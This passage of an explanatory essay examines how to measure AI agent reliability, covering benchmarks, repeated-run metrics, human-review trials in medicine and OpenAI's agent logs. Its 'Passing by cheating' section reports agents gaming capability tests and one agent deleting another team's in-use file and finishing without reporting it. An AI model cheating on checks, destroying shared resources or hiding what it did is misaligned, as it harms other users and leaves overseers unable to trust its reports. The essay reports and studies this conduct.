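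Because the test drops tasks that AI has mastered, its average score covers only the remaining work and could stay near 65% for years while Epoch hands one task after another to AI. The list of removed tasks would then be a better measure of automation than the score. The test is also small, with 11 tasks from a single organisation, and another employer might accept reports that Hong and colleagues would send back.

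### Changes a maintainer would merge

In programming, the people who maintain a program decide whether to merge a proposed change (make it part of the program). Half of the passing SWE-bench fixes in the previous section failed at this step. In October 2026 Cognition, a company that makes AI coding tools, launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

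If this means that maintainers would merge about half of the AI's changes, its value depends on how much it costs to identify that half. Suppose a reviewer catches every bad change, and a person then redoes those jobs from scratch. In the cost model's symbols, using the AI costs a + r + (1 − p)h per job, where p is its success rate, so it saves money when p is greater than (a + r)/h. With the invented fees from the translation example ($1 for the AI, $8 for the reviewer and $20 for the person), the threshold is 45%, and a success rate of 49.1% would save 82 cents on a $20 job. If review took half as long, the saving would be $4.82. Many rejected changes probably need only small repairs, which would increase the saving further.

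This arrangement is assistance, since a person approves each change. A project might need a much higher success rate before letting the AI merge its own changes, depending on how much harm a bad change could do. A bad change to a hobbyist's game is a nuisance, while one to a widely used encryption library could expose the data of millions of people.

### One family of models on four tests

The table compares recent versions of Claude Fable. Because the versions differ, the rows mainly show how much what counts as success varies.

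| Test | Version | Result | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Evaluators think a reasonable client would accept the project, and find it at least as good as a paid professional's |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | A maintainer would merge the change |
| Epoch Automation Reports, rubric score | Fable 5.1 | 65% | The output meets one requirement on Epoch's list, averaged over the tasks |
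| Epoch Automation Reports, employee standard | Fable 5.2 | Not met | The output meets the standard that Epoch sets for its own staff |
| AA-Briefcase | Fable 5 | 3% | The output meets every requirement of the task |

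## Repeated runs and changed conditions

Two AI agents with the same average success rate across many tasks can fail in very different ways. Suppose agents A and B both average 90%. A has a 90% chance of success on every task, while B always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the other 10%.

You can't tell A and B apart by running each task once, but you can by running each task repeatedly. Researchers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Both are averaged over the tasks.

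| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight attempts (pass@8) | almost 100% | 90% |
| Eight successes in eight attempts (pass^8) | 43% | 90% |

A suits work that is cheap to check. Suppose again that a free and perfect test rejects every wrong answer. When A fails, it can try again, and after three attempts it will have failed only one task in a thousand. At the invented fee of $1 per attempt, its attempts cost an average of about $1.11 per task. Trying again doesn't help B, so a person has to do a tenth of the tasks at $20 each, which brings the average cost to $3 per task.

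B suits unattended work if someone can recognise its hard cases in advance. For example, if it failed on every page with a size chart, the shop could send those pages to a translator and publish the rest unread, for about $3.20 per page including the cost of the translator's own errors. A could fail on any page. At $300 per error, its unchecked pages cost $31 each on average, more than the $23 for a translator working alone.

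If nobody can recognise the hard cases, B's pages also cost $31. B's errors may also be less fair, because they could fall on the same people every time, such as families that read Somali, while A's fall on random customers.

Real agents show both kinds of failure, as METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 did. Toloka, which sells data for training and testing AI, also reports both in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*. On about 74% of the tasks that a GPT or Claude model sometimes passed and sometimes failed, every failing run made the same mistake. Upgrading to a newer version mostly fixed these occasional failures, but the newer version still failed 93% to 99% of the tasks that the older one always failed. Toloka has a commercial interest in such gaps, but if the pattern holds, a check for one known mistake could catch many occasional failures.

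### Simulated customers

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k as a measure for agents. The benchmark simulates customer service for an online shop and an airline. A language model plays a customer, who might want to return an order or change a flight. The agent talks to the customer, follows the company's written rules, and uses software tools to look up and change records. A program then compares the database with the state it should be in. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training such agents, reports that the shop has 500 customers, 1,000 orders, 115 tasks and 15 tools, seven of which can change the records.

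Repetition matters in customer service because many people call with the same problem. In the shop, pass^8 is roughly the chance that eight customers with the same request would all get the right result. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 for the shop was below 25%.

To estimate pass^k, researchers run a task n times, count the c successes, and work out what share of all possible groups of k runs contain no failure:

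pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If four of five runs succeed, six of the ten possible pairs contain no failure, so pass^2 is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%.

Repeated runs can't reveal a mistake in the answer key. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Cuadron and colleagues that found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous requests. A good agent graded against a wrong answer key looks like B, because it fails the same task every time. If the key marked a flawless agent wrong on all 24 tasks, the agent would score 52%.

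### Four parts of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University developed a broader set of twelve reliability measures for AI agents. They based the set on four concerns that recur in how industries such as aviation and nuclear power judge reliability. The table gives the main formula for each concern, and every score runs from 0 to 1.

| Part | What it covers | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
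| Consistency | Whether the agent does the same thing each time | Average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| Robustness | Whether it still succeeds when conditions change | Success rate in changed conditions ÷ normal success rate, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether its confidence matches its results | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is its confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
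| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how badly | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations) |

Under the consistency formula, B scores 1, A scores 0.64, and an agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the score means little without the success rate. Other consistency measures cover whether the agent takes the same kinds of action in each run, takes them in the same order, and uses similar amounts of time and money.

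Predictability combines calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and results, so an agent that is 80% confident should be right 80% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, and 50% is no better than guessing. If A is right on 90% of tasks and reports 90% confidence on every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which outputs to check.

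The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent wipes a customer's records in 1% of conversations. If safety counted for a quarter of the overall score, this would lower the score by only 0.0025. They treat safety as a separate requirement, so good results elsewhere can't make up for poor safety.

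However, the safety score is also an average, in which minor violations have a weight of 0.25 and the most serious have a weight of 1. An agent that commits one of the most serious violations in 1% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as an agent that commits a minor violation in 4%. A hospital would need to know the number of serious violations as well as the score.

### Fifteen models, five runs per task

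Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 valid airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. People typically answer more than 90% of GAIA's questions correctly.

Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways:

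- **Wording:** GPT-4o rewrote each request in five ways to imitate hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and missing words.
- **Faults:** A fifth of the agent's calls to its tools ran into a simulated problem, such as a timeout or a server error.
- **Formats:** The tools returned the same information in a different form, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They also used GPT-4o to check the run records for broken rules.

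Success rates rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier than the open web does.

Outcomes remained inconsistent in every model. Agents tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. The formula may also contribute, because it gives consistent failure a high score. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time has improved, but its consistency score for that task falls from 1 to 0.

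Most models handled faults and changed formats well, but many did worse when requests were reworded. Rewording lowered performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. An airline agent in τ-bench has only a few tools, so a reworded request usually leads to the same actions. In GAIA, a reworded research question can start the agent on a different web search, and any misunderstanding then carries through the later steps. A hospital that tests a translation system only on neatly typed notes could therefore overestimate how well the system will handle its doctors' actual notes.

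The good results under simulated faults are weaker evidence than they seem. According to the paper's pseudocode, each fault was followed by up to three retries, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, so only about 2% of calls would end in a lasting failure. This is a much easier test than a database that stays down all afternoon.

The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a refund or a charge.

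### Confidence and actual success

These predictability results matter for selective automation, in which the AI keeps only the cases it is confident about. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models and was best in Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

Discrimination improved less. Rabanser and colleagues report that it has generally risen on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Many models have therefore become better at estimating their overall success rate, but not at predicting which tasks they will fail. A shop deciding which pages to send to a translator needs the second ability.

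The paper's detailed charts give a less favourable picture of the τ-bench results than its main text. Their captions describe all the agents as severely overconfident. For most agents, excluding the tasks they were least confident about raised the success rate no more than excluding random tasks would. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had some ability to identify their failures. This is hard to measure with 26 tasks, because an agent that succeeds on 90% of them fails only two or three, too few to establish whether it was less confident on those.

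In the invented example, selective automation cost the hospital about $507 per sheet because the AI got only 1% of its most confident sheets wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, it would get 5% of those sheets wrong too, and the cost would rise to about $1,907. An organisation would therefore have to test how well the AI's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on its own documents before relying on it.

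Asking the agent to rate itself is also crude. A second model could judge the work, or developers could train a program to predict failures from past runs. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-rating because it is the only method ordinary users can easily apply. Their results may therefore underestimate what a firm with good records of past work could achieve.

### Limits of the study

Rabanser and colleagues used a single agent setup for each benchmark. The same model could be more or less reliable with other tools and instructions, and some of the progress on the Remote Labor Index came from a better setup. Rabanser and colleagues also used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to judge the safety of much newer models.

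The τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks, so each task accounts for nearly four percentage points of the score. Running each task five times produces 130 conversations. Even if none contained a serious violation, the true rate of serious violations could be as high as about 2.3%, or somewhat higher because repeated runs of the same task aren't independent. That uncertainty may be acceptable for an agent that drafts replies for human staff, but an airline that lets an agent issue refunds would want a much more precise estimate.

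Where possible, the researchers turned off the random element in how a model chooses its words. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, don't allow this, so they ran with their usual settings. Since many of the newer models are reasoning models, the finding that progress was slow may understate how much consistency has improved.

The predictability score has the opposite bias because it partly reflects accuracy. An agent that succeeds half the time and always reports 50% confidence scores 0.75, while one that succeeds 90% of the time and always reports 90% scores 0.91. Neither agent's confidence helps predict which tasks it will fail. Some of the measured gain in reliability therefore comes from higher accuracy.

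A more basic objection is that AI may soon be good enough to make separate measures of reliability unnecessary. A model that never fails is automatically consistent, and full confidence in its answers is always justified. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at 100% accuracy. Below that, a model that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails at random. They also expect researchers to keep moving to harder tests as models improve.

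The objection is partly right for any particular task, because the gap between agents like A and B shrinks as success rates rise. With a 99% chance of success on every attempt, A's pass^8 would be 92%, and with 99.9% it would be above 99%. AI is improving fast enough that many routine tasks could reach this range soon. But companies usually give agents harder work once the easy work goes well, and the gap is large again on the harder work.

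### Newer models

The models in the study are now at least six months old. In late November 2026, the findings on the project's dashboard, Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, still showed small improvements over 24 months of development. They apparently don't yet cover recent models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable.

Two benchmarks from that month cover newer models, though neither repeats the Princeton measurements. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions are grouped into families of four similar questions. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly and got at least one right in every family. On average, they got all four right in 85.8% of families.

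If the models failed independently on each question, success rates of 96% to 98% would mean getting all four questions in a family right 85% to 92% of the time. The failures therefore seem to be thinly spread, more like A's than B's. But the questions within a family differ, so a model could be failing the same one every time. Kelly and colleagues at Google also chose questions partly because a failure would be shocking, which probably makes models look worse than they would on a random set of easy questions. Most of the best models' remaining errors may involve images, since visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the test.

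The other benchmark, ShellBench, gives agents 100 everyday tasks, with short requests and untidy workspaces full of emails, calendar exports, spreadsheets and receipts. The OpenClaw Foundation, which supports open-source software for AI agents, built it with several partners. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* that even agents with the leading models fail to complete about four tasks in ten. Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026) reports that the test covered 12 models and 53,100 runs, with GPT-6 Astra in the lead. It also reports inconsistent results between runs and safety failures in 15.7% of attempts. A company that lets an agent work in employees' mailboxes might care more about the safety failures than about the unfinished tasks.

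### Passing by cheating

Agents sometimes pass tests by cheating, which can greatly inflate their success rates. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that it found cheating in all of its capability tests (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). In Kouremetis's audit of 1,518 runs on security exercises (*Every Model Cheats*, 2026), the average pass rate was 41.5%, but it fell to 26.1% without the passes that involved cheating.

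Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The results include:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
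| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one of the scenarios, an agent had to free up space in storage that several software teams shared (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A test that measured only the free space would have counted the run as a success.

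The scenarios presumably all give the agent an opportunity to cheat, so a company can't use these rates to predict how often an agent will cheat on the company's own work. The rates are more useful for comparing models. One of the two Gemini 4 models cheated more than twice as often as the other, so a low rate for one model is weak evidence about others from the same developer.

Cheating can do more damage than an ordinary mistake because the result is more likely to pass the checks. Suppose the hospital rejects any translated sheet that contains a term its software doesn't recognise. An agent could get a sheet through by deleting the sentence with that term, which might be the one about cold or blue fingers. In the invented example, a reviewed sheet cost $509 and 1% of sheets went out wrong. If a fifth of the AI's errors were deletions like this and the reviewer missed them all, 1.8% of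 sheets would go out wrong and the cost per sheet would rise to $909.

It also matters whether the cheating is spread out or concentrated. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that an agent cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others. If that scenario involves deleting shared files, the agent's owner can withdraw the permission to delete them and let the agent do the rest of its work. The same average could mean that the agent cheats rarely but in every scenario, in which case withdrawing a single permission would not solve the problem.

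## Trials in which people check the AI's work

The hospital's case for reviewed translation rested on the assumption that the reviewer catches about 80% of the AI's errors. Many organisations assume something similar when they let an AI draft something because a person will look at it before it takes effect. Trials with human reviewers can test this assumption.

Such trials measure up to three things: how accurate the final result is, how many of the AI's errors the person catches, and how long the check takes. An accurate final result doesn't show that the person catches many errors, though the two are easy to confuse. If the AI gets 5% of the hospital's sheets wrong and the reviewer corrects 80% of those, 99% of the sheets go out right. If a better AI gets only 1% wrong, 99% still go out right even if the reviewer corrects none of them, though the hospital is then paying for a check that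 doesn't improve the results.

People can be better at correcting an AI's errors than another person's and still make less accurate final decisions when working with the AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes an experiment in which a second reader made the final decision on mammograms (breast X-rays) after a first reading by either an AI or a person. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had done that reading than if a person had. Yet final accuracy was 80.8% with the AI and 85.0% with a person, because the AI raised more false alarms, which gave the second readers more errors to correct.

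### Teams compared with people and AI alone

Most trials report only the accuracy of the final result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly with older AI that classified or predicted things. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations.

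| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Results combined | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of +0.53 means that the average result with AI beats about 70% of the results without it. So AI usually helped people, but in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, a person and an AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

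The 2024 analysis found that teams gained when people were better than the AI and lost when the AI was better. If this still holds, teams will fall behind the AI alone on more and more tasks as models improve. The 2026 analysis found that people improved most when the AI was better than they were, which is compatible with the 2024 result. For example, a weak chess player with a strong program will play much better than they would alone, but worse than the program if they sometimes overrule it.

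This casts doubt on whether adding a person always improves accuracy, but it doesn't show that organisations should stop checking AI's work. In many of the experiments, the AI advised a person who made the decision, which is a different job from checking finished work. Average scores also give no extra weight to dangerous errors, which may be the ones a reviewer is there to catch. The comparison with the better of the two rests on only 171 results, and the studies differ greatly from one another. For the 2026 analysis, AI agents also searched for papers and extracted the data, and people audited only 30 papers at each step.

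Trials with doctors show the same pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes one from 2024, in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, though part of that gap may be due to the researchers' skill at writing prompts. Doctors took an average of 519 seconds per case with the model and 565 without it, which could also be due to chance.

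Teams of doctors and AI did better in later trials. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions from language models, Goh and colleagues found in 2025 that doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In 2026, Everett and colleagues found that AI improved diagnosis whether it gave its opinion before or after the doctor did. The teams did not clearly beat the AI alone in either trial.

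### How often people accept a wrong answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides enough detail to calculate a catch rate. The researchers built CORA, an assistant that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. In the trial, 46 doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After answering each question, they saw CORA's answer and its sources, and could change their answer. The researchers didn't plant any of CORA's mistakes.

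The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The next table, calculated from the paper's counts, compares the doctors' final answers with CORA's.

| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

The doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases in which CORA was wrong, a catch rate of 34%. In all 31, the doctor had already answered correctly before seeing CORA's answer. In the other 61, the doctor either started out wrong and stayed wrong (44) or gave up a right answer (17). Chanda and colleagues report a higher figure, 65%, because they count only the 48 cases in which the doctor was right at first. Their figure measures how often doctors keep a right answer after seeing a wrong one from CORA. The catch rate also includes the cases the doctor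 got wrong at first, because reviewers also have to deal with errors in things they don't know.

CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have scored about five points higher by always accepting its answer. They caught 31 of CORA's errors but gave a wrong answer in 67 other cases where CORA was right.

Doctors who had been right were much more likely to give up their answer when they thought that a source supported CORA's wrong one. They did so in 15 of 23 such cases, compared with 2 of 25 cases in which they saw no such support. Trusting the sources was still reasonable on average, because CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the doctors who checked an answer found a source that supported it, and 66% of the time otherwise.

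Explanations in general seem to have this double effect. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people improved more when the AI explained its answers. But *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which deliberately skewed AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't prevent this.

In the invented hospital example, a catch rate of 34% would raise the cost of a reviewed sheet from $509 to nearly $1,700, more than three times the cost of a translator's own sheet. This isn't a forecast for translation, because a reviewer who reads both languages can compare the translation with the original, while the doctors had no answer key.

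### Planted errors and misleading advice

Researchers can also add errors to the AI's output on purpose, so that there are enough to study. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports such a trial from the summer of 2025. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI and judging its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

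Doctors with unaltered recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and those with altered ones did so in 76.1%. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the second group was right in about 62% of those. So they often reached the right diagnosis despite the bad advice, but the course didn't fully protect them from it. Some may not have looked at the advice at all, so the 62% isn't quite the rate at which doctors caught errors.

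People can also act on an AI's mistake even when their own assessment is correct. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw misleading estimates from a language model while they put breast images into standard risk categories and recommended next steps. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they changed their recommendation to match the wrong estimate. A trial that scored only the categories would have missed this, although the recommendation is what affects the patient.

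Experience seems to help people avoid being misled by an AI's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature as suspicious, the inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. With so few readers the exact figures mean little, but students were also more easily misled in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray reading. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and 9.6 among students.

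When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 points among all participants. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the AI would improve average accuracy even if it were wrong almost three quarters of the time. A positive average effect is therefore weak evidence that people catch the AI's errors.

The published rates of over-reliance are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, which the paper reports as 7%. But the 560 include all the cases where the AI was right. If the AI was wrong in a fifth of the 560, the 38 would be about a third of its errors. Right advice led the pathologists to correct 29 wrong judgements, so on this question the AI did slightly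 more harm than good. Under time pressure, they didn't accept wrong advice more often, but when they accepted it, their estimates were further from the truth.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and that in 12 of those the pathologist harmed the result by adopting the AI's error. Those 12 are 10% of the AI's errors but only 0.2% of all observations, mainly because the AI was rarely wrong. Pathologists could still have caught well under 90% of the errors, because the paper's strict definition of harm presumably leaves out cases they would have got wrong anyway.

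### The Swedish breast-screening trial

In these experiments, people looked at the AI's answer and decided whether to believe it. People and AI can also divide up the work. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams that divided the work did better, though they stress that this is only a correlation. The best test of such a division is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI.

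In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist then read those with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

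Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) published the latest results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They focus on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing, either before the next round or within two years of the last one. The table combines figures from HealthDay (2026), the medical reference service epocrates and a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

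| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | |

Overall accuracy would be a useless measure here because so few of the women screened have cancer. A program that called every mammogram normal would be right for more than 99% of the women.

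The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but the 12% drop in interval cancers, about 11 fewer women in a group of 53,000, is not. The trial aimed to show that interval cancers don't become meaningfully more common with AI, and it succeeded. ecancer, a cancer news site, went further and reported that AI reduces cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%.

The trial is much better evidence than the laboratory studies for hospitals that want to adopt the same arrangement. Its results already include any cancers the radiologists missed because they trusted the AI too much. But it tests the arrangement as a whole, so it leaves several questions about the AI itself unanswered.

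The most important is whether the AI could clear low-risk mammograms with no radiologist at all. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, and the published rates count a cancer as found whether the AI gave it a high score or a radiologist spotted it in a low-risk image. To justify unattended use, researchers would need to know how many cancers the radiologists found among the women whom the AI would have cleared. The trial also had no group with a single radiologist and no AI, so it can't separate the benefit of the AI's marks from that of sending the riskiest mammograms to a second reader. (Medical systems that do act without a clinician come up in a later section.)

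The 44% reduction in reading workload leaves out other work, such as calling women back for more tests, so it doesn't mean that screening costs 44% less. AI can also move work to another stage of screening. In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, replacing the second radiologist with AI halved the number of independent human readings but increased the number of cases that needed a further decision by 38%, according to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*.

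The hospital could copy MASAI's design by having one reviewer read every discharge sheet and a second reviewer read the 30% on which the AI is least confident. If the second reviewer catches 80% of the errors the first one misses, this would cut the cost per sheet from $509 to about $167, using the earlier figures. A second review of every sheet would cut it further, to $117, because errors are so expensive. The main reason to use the AI's score would therefore be a shortage of reviewers, which is also a large part of the case for AI in breast screening.

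### Faster work still needs the worker

Some trials measure how much faster people work with AI, rather than how accurately. These trials have become difficult to run. METR (2026) said in February that its trials with software developers were probably missing the keenest users of AI, mainly because developers now expected so much help from it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Some developers also chose different kinds of tasks when they had AI agents, so the work with and without AI was no longer the same.

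METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot study published in November 2026, avoids both problems by giving everyone AI and the same task. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes (further trains) an AI model. The researchers randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

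People therefore spent 45% less time on the task with the newer model than with the older one. This doesn't mean that Fable 5 could do 45% of such tasks, or 45% of this one, alone. The 4.4 hours might consist of small decisions without which the AI would have made no progress, or of work that the AI could have done just as well if the person had let it. To find out which, researchers would have to compare the participants' results with those of the AI working alone. The task is also unusually easy to check, because anyone can time the program. In work where someone has to read the output closely, checking could take up much of the time saved.

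## Records of AI agents at work in companies

Staff at a company decide which tasks they do with AI and how they check the results, whereas a researcher decides both in a trial. The software's logs of company work cover far more work than any trial, but most published logs come from businesses that sell the AI.

### OpenAI's research staff

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes how the company's research staff use AI agents. A follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), came out in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents finished, without human intervention, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

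The success rate also depended on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

The September account explains how OpenAI arrives at such figures. The tasks are whatever the staff asked agents to do, and "staff" includes managers and people who build infrastructure. An AI classifier judges from the records whether each task succeeded. Task length is an estimate of how long a person would need, whereas METR pays people to do most of its tasks and times them. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't establish.

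Leaving out tasks with no clear outcome could change the success rate considerably. If a quarter of the tasks had no clear outcome and 46% of the rest succeeded, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 35% to 60%. The true figure is probably nearer the middle of that range, but tasks with unclear outcomes may well go worse than the others, since a researcher who abandons a hopeless session often doesn't say whether the task succeeded.

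The mix of tasks changed too, as The Rundown AI points out. Between January and August, OpenAI's staff used agents more for every kind of work, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs. Agents do well at monitoring. If they always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, an increase in monitoring from 10% to 39% of these tasks would raise the overall success rate from about 30% to 46%, even if the agents had not improved. Better models surely explain part of the real increase, but the published figures don't show how much.

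The October figures can also be roughly compared with METR's time horizons. If the two groups of tasks are taken to last 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoint of each range), a curve through the two success rates gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, which is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's comparison implied for OpenAI. On benchmark tasks, the best models reportedly have a 50% horizon of about a working week. A curve through only two points is unreliable, and some of the staff may have used older models. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that success on tidy, self-contained tasks overstates what agents can do unaided inside a company's own systems.

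### Tasks finished with help

Many of the tasks that agents complete at OpenAI count as assistance. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September account involved at least one human intervention. Some of these interventions were probably passing suggestions that the agent didn't need. But a team that wanted to leave agents running overnight could count on only the remaining tasks, plus any helped tasks that would have succeeded anyway.

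Agents' success rates, 79% in monitoring and 25% on inference code, are also not enough to show which work is ready for automation. Suppose an engineer's work on a piece of inference code costs $600, an agent's attempt costs $50, and a review that catches every bad attempt costs $75. By the rule used earlier for software changes, trying the agent first saves money if it succeeds more than 21% of the time, so 25% is just enough. In monitoring, the answer depends on the kinds of errors behind the 21% of failures. A false alarm takes someone a few minutes to deal with, but a missed fault may waste days of computing on thousands of chips because nobody else is checking for it.

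OpenAI also reports how long its agents run. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight hours each, for every workday of human labour, and The Rundown AI gives an average of 5.7 per researcher for October. These figures measure running time, so eight hours spent on a dead end count as much as eight hours spent solving the problem. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly says that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

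OpenAI has an interest in the result because it sells the agents and hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also announced in 2025 that it would have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and in its September account it used its own measurements to declare that it had met the goal. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could fit this definition and still fail at most tasks that would take a skilled researcher that long.

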